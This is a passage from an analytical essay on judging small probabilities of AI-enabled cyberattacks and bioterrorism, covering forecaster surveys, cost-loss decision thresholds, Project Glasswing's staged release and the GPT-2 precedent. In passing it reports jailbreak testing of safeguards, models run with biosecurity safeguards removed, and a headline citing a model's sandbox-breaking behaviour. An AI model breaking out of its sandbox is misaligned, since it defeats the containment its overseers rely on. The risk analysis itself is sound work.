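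It helps to restate a risk over the whole period that a decision covers, and then ask whether an early period without incidents would be reassuring. It would be if the danger depends on one unknown fact, such as whether a certain group already has a certain tool, but it would hardly be reassuring if attackers find new flaws all the time.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

A calculated risk is only the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. To get the actual chance, one has to allow for a flaw in the argument:

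P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analyst puts the risk of an attack at 1%, the analyst's reasoning is 90% likely to be sound, and the risk is 20% if the reasoning is unsound. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.029, or 2.9%. The table uses the same 90% and 20% and changes only the analyst's figure.

| Analyst's figure | Total |
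|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 2.0% |

Correcting for possible mistakes in the argument hardly changes large probabilities, but it overwhelms small ones. An analyst who spends a month lowering an estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% has achieved almost nothing, and would have done better to look for those mistakes.

Ord and colleagues take their main example from physics. In 1999, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had around 30 steps. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The collider had been running for five years before two other researchers noticed a flaw. The argument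 relied on the Earth having survived so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe that.

But when those researchers corrected the flaw, their estimate fell even lower, to less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of disaster if the reasoning fails needs as much support as the other numbers. In the first example, lowering that chance from 20% to 2% would cut the total from 2.9% to 1.1%. A sensible figure is usually the probability one gave to disaster before hearing the argument.

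Forecasts about AI hacking are more prone to this error than physics is, because they depend on guesses about what criminals will do and how fast AI will improve. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, for example, assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough, so readers had to add the chance of one themselves.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments both put the risk at 1%, and each is 90% likely to be sound, both fail only one time in a hundred and the total risk drops to about 1.2%. A later safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider took a similar approach with three arguments, each covering the case where the previous ones were wrong. But two reports that both assume criminals will keep using stolen passwords amount to little more than one argument.

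The same reasoning applies to very high probabilities. Someone who calculates a 99% chance of catastrophe should also allow for a mistake in their calculation, which will usually lower the number.

### A low risk that depends on a late date

Sometimes a risk looks low mainly because the forecaster expects a dangerous ability to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

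Most respondents expected AI to match a group of top virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a group by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Much of the original reassurance came from expecting AI to pass the test later, as a rough calculation shows. The 1.5% risk applied if AI passed by early 2026. Someone who believed both figures could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. (These figures are group medians, which need not be consistent with each other as one person's estimates should be, so the true limit may differ.) Once AI passed the test, that person should have raised their risk estimate fivefold, even though nothing about terrorists or laboratories had changed.

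Forecasters in a later survey gave a lower figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 superforecasters and experts, answering after o3's result, again gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. This panel was different from the first, and its survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. Its members may have thought the test mattered less than the first panel did, or many of them may not have taken the result into account.

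One way to find this error is to ask what the risk would be if the ability arrived next month, and then how likely that is. A security chief who feels safe until 2028 because experts expect elite AI-written exploits in 2031 may find that the expected date is the only reason to feel safe. Forecast dates for AI abilities should have wide ranges. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold by 2025, and it did.

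A small probability can also depend on safeguards. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against misuse and the law required sellers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. Someone who quotes the 0.4% is also forecasting that those safeguards will exist and work.

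### Vivid dangers and false alarms

It is easy to imagine a chatbot coaching a beginner through making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of part of this scenario. Over eight weeks, novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt tasks that resembled the steps of reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models, some of which had biosecurity safeguards removed.

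Before the results came out, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, which in a trial of 153 participants is about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a 27% success rate would have meant about twenty people in the AI group.

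Virologists made the highest forecasts for the AI group, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters in one field had underestimated how soon AI would pass a hard test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Anyone who reacted to the first surprise by raising all their estimates would have done worse on the second question.

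Something similar happened with AI tools for criminals. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, people on cybercrime forums began selling "dark AI" products, supposedly language models built or modified for crime. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports on a study of these forums up to the end of 2025, which Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented. The products drew some enthusiasm at first but had little impact. Many aspiring criminals also tried ordinary tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic skills to commit crimes with them. AI helped mainly with routine work, since most coding in cybercrime resembles the administration of a small start-up.

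The study is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into capable hackers by the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence about skilled groups, who have less reason to discuss their methods on a forum. It also ended before Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

The "cyber Pearl Harbor" is an older false alarm. Twenty-five years without one count heavily against some forecasts and hardly at all against others.

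| Chance given each year | Probability of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

People who repeatedly said that such an attack was likely within a few years were almost certainly overestimating the risk. A forecast of 3% a year is consistent with there having been no attack so far. Whether there has been one depends on the definition, because a broad definition might include the NotPetya worm.

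Warnings that don't give a probability are harder to assess. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci quoted a prediction by the US Centers for Disease Control that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. In February 2020 she gave a similar warning about the coronavirus and was right. Slate Star Codex doesn't count the first as a failed prediction, because she was saying only that the epidemic might become very bad, and such warnings may have helped to contain it. That is fair to her, but if no outcome can count against a warning, people can't use it to judge how worried to be.

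One way to test a vivid forecast is to ask the same person about the wider category. The chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack with an AI-written exploit can't be higher than the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack of any kind. If the forecaster gives the first 20% and the second 10%, the vivid details have affected the first estimate.

### Answers that drift away from zero

Survey averages can overstate tiny risks even when nearly everyone answers sensibly. Suppose 95% of respondents think an event has a 0.1% chance, and the other 5% answer 50%, either because they misread the question or because they mean "no idea". The mean is then 2.6%, which is 26 times what almost everyone believes. Mistakes don't cancel out near zero, because an answer can be 50 percentage points too high but at most 0.1 too low.

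Rounding also distorts small probabilities. About three-quarters of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied were multiples of five percentage points. A forecaster who uses only these multiples has to report a 1% belief as either 0% or 5%, and so either dismisses the risk or overstates it fivefold.

Correcting for this by pushing everyone's numbers towards zero would be a mistake. Nearly a fifth of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that forecasters in such a tournament were slightly overconfident, by about 3%, particularly in their most confident forecasts. So practised forecasters may give probabilities too close to 0 or 100% on short questions, while people who rarely use probabilities may not go close enough. Asking "one chance in how many?" makes it easy to answer one in 2,000,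 and taking the median limits the effect of a few strange answers.

### A few per cent for anything imaginable

A 3% chance per year is a strong claim, because it means the event should happen about once every 33 years. People who have learned not to say zero often say 3% instead for events they can't rule out, such as AI shutting down a country's electricity grid next year, because "a few per cent" sounds modest.

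Small probabilities that are too high are easier to spot in a list than one at a time. Suppose someone gives each of twenty disasters a 3% chance of happening per year. Together, these forecasts imply an average of six disasters in the next ten years. If the same list would have seemed just as reasonable ten years ago, and none of the disasters has ever happened, most of the numbers are probably too high.

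Doubt about one's own reasoning can inflate small probabilities in the same way. Anyone can assume a 10% chance of having missed something and a 20% chance of disaster in that case, and so get 2% for any disaster. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. AI hacking does have a plausible mechanism, because people can describe how a worm would spread and have watched earlier worms do it. The claim that AI might do something terrible to the banks lacks one until someone explains what the AI would do and how.

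### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic unless you give him $100. Even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it, the expected number of deaths is a thousand, so paying seems like a bargain. If you hesitate, he can name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Sceptics sometimes say that warnings about AI work the same way, with a huge stake making up for a negligible probability.

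*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take a warning seriously at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. It answers that the objection about tiny probabilities isn't really relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny. That works against someone who thinks a 3% chance is negligible, but it doesn't help much if the 3% was made up, since a large probability is as easy to invent as a large harm.

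When a forecast is about the end of civilisation, even a tiny probability gives an enormous expected loss. Most forecasts about AI hacking avoid this problem because the harm has a limit. For a worm that would do $10 billion of damage, a 3% chance means an expected loss of $300 million, while a one in a billion chance means an expected loss of $10, which is small enough to ignore.

Ord and colleagues think that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths certainly deserves attention, although the same extra chance of a house fire does not. That chance amounts to an expected thousand deaths, as in the mugging. But physicists can describe how a collider might cause a disaster and then look for evidence, such as the survival of stars that cosmic rays have been striking for billions of years, while nobody can investigate the stranger's magic. When a worry seems to depend entirely on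 the size of the stake, it helps to replace the stake with the worst loss of that kind that has actually happened. If the argument then fails, the probability needs much better support before anyone relies on it.

### Telling a supported 3% from an invented one

Few small probabilities come from large statistical samples, and it would be unreasonable to require them to. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. But forecasters can provide a number that other people can break into parts and examine.

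*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, uses a simple model that combines past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also shows a significant effect in a study of operational risk. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median figures, though all with high uncertainty.

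If the extra half a percentage point of probability accounts for the 10,000 expected deaths, the average epidemic in this model kills about two million people. A reader who thinks 200,000 is more realistic can divide the expected deaths by ten and keep the rest of the estimate, which wouldn't be possible with only the 3% figure.

When a forecaster doesn't explain how they reached a small probability, a few follow-up questions can help show whether they had reasons for it. Someone who gives a 3% chance of a $1 billion AI-driven attack next year should give a much lower chance of a $100 billion one, and about 11% for the smaller attack over four years if the annual risk stays the same. Someone who answers "a few per cent" to all three questions is expressing a vague sense of risk. Readers can also ask what news would move the forecast to 1% or 10%. A forecaster with a reason for the 3% can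 usually name something specific, such as a downloadable model that passes a certain test or a year in which hospitals install their updates within two days.

The 3.3% chance of a billion-dollar attack by 2028 came from multiplying the chances of conditional steps and adding the chance of a second route to the same harm. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones came from measurements, but the chances that attackers would use the ability and do that much damage were guesses. Doubling both guesses raises the total to 6.9%, and halving both lowers it to 2.4%. A range of about 2 to 7% would be more honest, with a note that most of the uncertainty is about what criminals will do.

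## When a small probability is enough to act on

Whether a 3% chance of an attack justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much it would save. Weather forecasters use a rule for such decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who takes it pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of pL. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, a ratio called the action threshold.

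Few precautions prevent the whole loss. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) therefore compares the cost of protection only with the damage it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and averts a fraction e of a loss L, the probability threshold for acting becomes C/(eL).

Suppose a hospital group would lose $100 million in a serious attack and could spend $2 million this year to install security updates within two days instead of thirty. If faster updates were certain to prevent the loss, the threshold would be 2%. If they prevented half of it, as the table assumes, the threshold would be 4%.

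| Chance of the attack this year | Average loss averted | Gain or loss after paying $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| 20% | $10 million | +$8 million |
| 60% | $30 million | +$28 million |

Experts who say 1% and 5% disagree about whether the group should spend the money. Experts who say 20% and 60% agree that it should, although their disagreement sounds much bigger. (It would matter for a $15 million programme with the same effect, which has a threshold of 30%.)

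The rule also limits how much it is worth paying to settle a dispute. If the group's managers think 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, their own estimate is 3% and they shouldn't act. A study that settled the question would have an even chance of showing that 5% was right, which would gain them $500,000, so the study would be worth at most $250,000.

The probability in this rule should be the hospital group's own risk, not the chance of an attack somewhere. If there is a 3.3% chance of a billion-dollar attack somewhere by 2028, and such an attack would hit one hospital group in twenty, it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the group's risk. A 5% estimate for the group would then have to come mostly from more ordinary attacks. The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. If losing $100 million would force the group to close hospitals, the loss should count as more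 than $100 million, which lowers the threshold.

### The cost of false alarms

If the group acts whenever its forecast is 5%, and its forecasts are well calibrated, 19 in 20 alarms will be false. Anyone who counts only the alarms will therefore think the policy was wrong 95% of the time. But twenty such programmes cost $40 million and avert half of one $100 million loss, so the group comes out $10 million ahead.

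Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. They suppose that answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and that a wolf would kill three sheep, worth $600 in total. On these figures, the boy should call for help if he thinks there is a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine calls in ten would be false alarms. In the fable, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

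Roulston and Smith then built a model in which people respond less often to warnings when the threshold for issuing them is low, because more of those warnings are false. In one version, high probabilities come up as often as low ones, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution is then 58%, far above C/L. Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings at the time.

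The risk of false alarms is a weaker reason to stay quiet about a 5% risk when the danger is rare. Forecasters then almost never have grounds for a confident warning, so if they wait for one, they will hardly ever warn anybody. In the model, when events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for warning saved less than 5% of the expected cost. The model is only an illustration, because little was known about how false alarms change people's responses.

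The hospital group can also count lost trust as a cost. Suppose each false alarm makes staff slower to respond to later warnings, and the managers value this damage at $1 million. The threshold rises from 4% to (2 + 1)/(50 + 1), or 5.9%, so a 5% forecast is no longer enough to act on. Telling staff beforehand that the chance is about one in twenty should reduce this cost, because they would then have no reason to conclude from a quiet year that the warning was a mistake.

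### Smaller steps, and precautions that pay anyway

A manager whose estimate is below the threshold may still have good reason to prepare. Suppose the group puts the chance of an attack in the coming year at 3%, but expects to know more in six months, when the estimate has a one in four chance of being 9% and a three in four chance of being 1%. Starting the full programme now would lose $500,000 on average. Waiting and starting it only if the estimate reaches 9% would gain $2.5 million in one case out of four, or $625,000 on average.

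Spending $200,000 now on a list of the group's machines and a rehearsal is worthwhile if the group couldn't otherwise act quickly enough later. This assumes that the attack doesn't come during the wait and that the new information arrives on time. Waiting is also a poor idea when the choice can't be undone. A company can loosen restrictions on its model after six quiet months, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

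Some precautions save money even if the feared attack never comes. If faster updates also saved the hospital group $1.6 million a year in losses from smaller, ordinary attacks, the updates' net cost would be $400,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.8%. Both the expert who says 1% and the one who says 5% would then favor the updates.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is a good example, because many intruders log in with stolen passwords. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 recommends it, along with safer default settings and detailed logs. For governments, IAPS suggests better reporting of cyber incidents, steady funding for the public databases of known flaws, and purchasing rules that require suppliers to write more secure software.

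Promised benefits still need checking. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed updates at least once a month. Almost half said they lacked the staff or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their machines. If a $2 million programme at such an organisation would avert only a tenth of a $100 million loss, the loss would have to be at least 20% likely to justify the programme, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

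### Project Glasswing and GPT-2

Anthropic's response to Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, began with restricted access, which the company then widened in stages.

- **April 2026:** A dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised open-source security groups $4 million in donations on top of the $100 million in usage credits.
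- **2 June:** Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. It set them to be overcautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted defenders got the same model, under the name Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards.
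- **21 August:** Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, without letting them give it other instructions.
- **9 November:** Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

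Early access reduces the danger only if defenders repair the flaws before attackers find them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

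Outsiders had to take much on trust while the flaws remained unrepaired, but most of the 90 days that maintainers usually get for repairs had not yet passed. Repairs were going better where organisations were fixing their own code. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic's decision to end the restriction is harder to assess. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, it announced that it had them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering no safeguards sufficient to releasing the model publicly in under three months. With the release, Anthropic published evidence that outsiders had tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting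 round the safeguards, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. But Anthropic's posts in May and early June had not specified what test the safeguards would have to pass, so readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met its standard or the standard had changed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs. It released a small version but withheld the largest because of possible misuse, such as fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

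The lack of apparent harm from GPT-2 doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to delay its full release. The delay held back one model for nine months, and OpenAI could have ended it at any time. Even a small chance of serious misuse might have justified the delay if it would have prevented much of the harm. That is doubtful, because no software update could protect readers from fake news, and by August 2019 two graduate students had built and published their own version of the full model. The case for delay was stronger with Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had measured the model's ability to write exploits and defenders could use the time to repair specific flaws.

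### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and some critics think nobody can supply a usable one for AI disasters. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI to serve as a reference class, which is a group of similar cases used to estimate a probability. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers.

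Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For AI there are no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so estimates of catastrophic risk depend on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

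Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all with true chances below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Nobody has close to a thousand resolved questions about AI disasters, so the objection still holds in practice.

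Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess is not enough, particularly when the burden falls unevenly, as it would if a government banned the open release of AI models. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

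The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that a greater possible harm lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously, so someone who wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk has more to prove than someone who wants to investigate it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

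Nobody needed an exact probability to see that a delay was worthwhile. But delaying a launch has few downsides, and Price's principle doesn't account for a precaution's downsides or its chance of working. The principle is a good reason to listen to a warning, but it isn't enough by itself to justify any particular policy.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell tries to assume as little as possible. He argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of AI far beyond human ability within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take.

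One commenter objected that companies, universities and governments are already working on the problem, and that nobody can make a technology safe before it exists. Both objections are about e, the share of the loss that another dollar of precaution would avert. If e is close to zero, even a high probability doesn't justify the spending. Another commenter objected that ten years without such AI would hardly distinguish a forecast of 2% from one of 0.002%, but the same is true of any single forecast of a rare event.

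The two sides disagree more about the probability than about what to do. Price and Chappell mainly defend investigation and caution, which can be cheap, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restrictions on AI development, which would be very expensive. Someone could accept a 0.4% risk of extinction as a rough guess, fund research because of it, and still think the guess too weak a basis for banning anything.

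### What carries over to hacking

The objection that forecasters lack past cases to work from is much weaker for AI hacking over the next year or two. Insurers and governments have records of earlier worms and break-ins, and several groups have measured the trend in AI's hacking ability and how far downloadable models lag behind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful and that a good record on them is evidence of skill. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include a hospital group deciding how to protect its network.

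Their objection still applies to the last steps towards harm, where nobody has a tested theory of how criminals will behave or a good record of predicting it. The political argument applies whenever a government uses such a forecast to restrict other people, for example by forbidding a company to publish a model.

Price's unequal burden of proof applies here in a milder form, because the damage from a worm has a limit. Chappell's case for research applies more easily, since testing a model's hacking ability costs much less than a large attack would.

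Even an unreliable probability can settle some decisions. For example, the chance of a billion-dollar attack by 2028 is estimated at roughly 2 to 7%. Suppose a government programme would avert a quarter of a $1 billion loss.

| Cost of the programme | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 1.2% | Worth it anywhere in the range |
| $10 million | 4% | Depends on the estimate |
| $30 million | 12% | Not worth it anywhere in the range |

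Only the $10 million programme requires a better forecast. The thresholds are probably somewhat too high, because the forecast is for a loss of at least $1 billion and the average loss would be larger.

### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

People tend to read later news as support for their decision to act, or not act, on a forecast. This is harder to do if they wrote down beforehand which results would change their estimate.

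Such a note can become useful quickly. When IAPS wrote about Mythos Preview, no AI had completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including that one. A water company that had planned to raise its estimate when this happened would have had to do so within weeks.

The hospital group now puts the chance of an attack in the coming year at 3%. It could write the following plan, in which each new estimate covers the twelve months after 1 June 2027.

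| What happens by 1 June 2027 | New estimate | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| In a published government test, a model that anyone can download breaks into a simulated network with active defenders, using at most 100 million tokens | 9% | Starts the $2 million programme |
| One of three security companies named in advance confirms that criminals entered a hospital with a zero-day exploit that an AI wrote | 9% | Starts the $2 million programme |
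| Neither happens, although a government has run the test and all three companies have published reports on hospital break-ins | 1% | Keeps the list of machines up to date and spends no more |
| Neither happens, and the test or any of the reports is missing | 3% | Looks again in six months |

The plan requires evidence to lower the estimate as well as to raise it. If nobody runs the test or looks for the break-ins, a lack of evidence is hardly reassuring.

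The managers can also check the plan against their current estimate of 3%. They should expect to move to 1% three times as often as to 9%, because only then do the possible results average 3%. If they think the two moves are equally likely, they already believe the risk is higher than 3% and should say so now. A new benchmark record by a leading company isn't in the table because the managers expect one, and their current estimate already allows for it.

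A measure of attackers' speed could be added. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The latest figure probably exaggerates the fall, because a flaw disclosed in April can't yet have taken a year to exploit. A fairer measure would be the number of flaws disclosed in a given month that attackers used within thirty days.

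Other people's forecasts can also serve as triggers once someone makes them precise. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic restated its six-to-twelve-month forecast, now saying that "many other AI companies" would have models like Mythos Preview. It didn't define "many" or name a test. The hospital group could count three companies as "many" and require their models to score at least 165, Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The group could then check the prediction on 2 June 2027.
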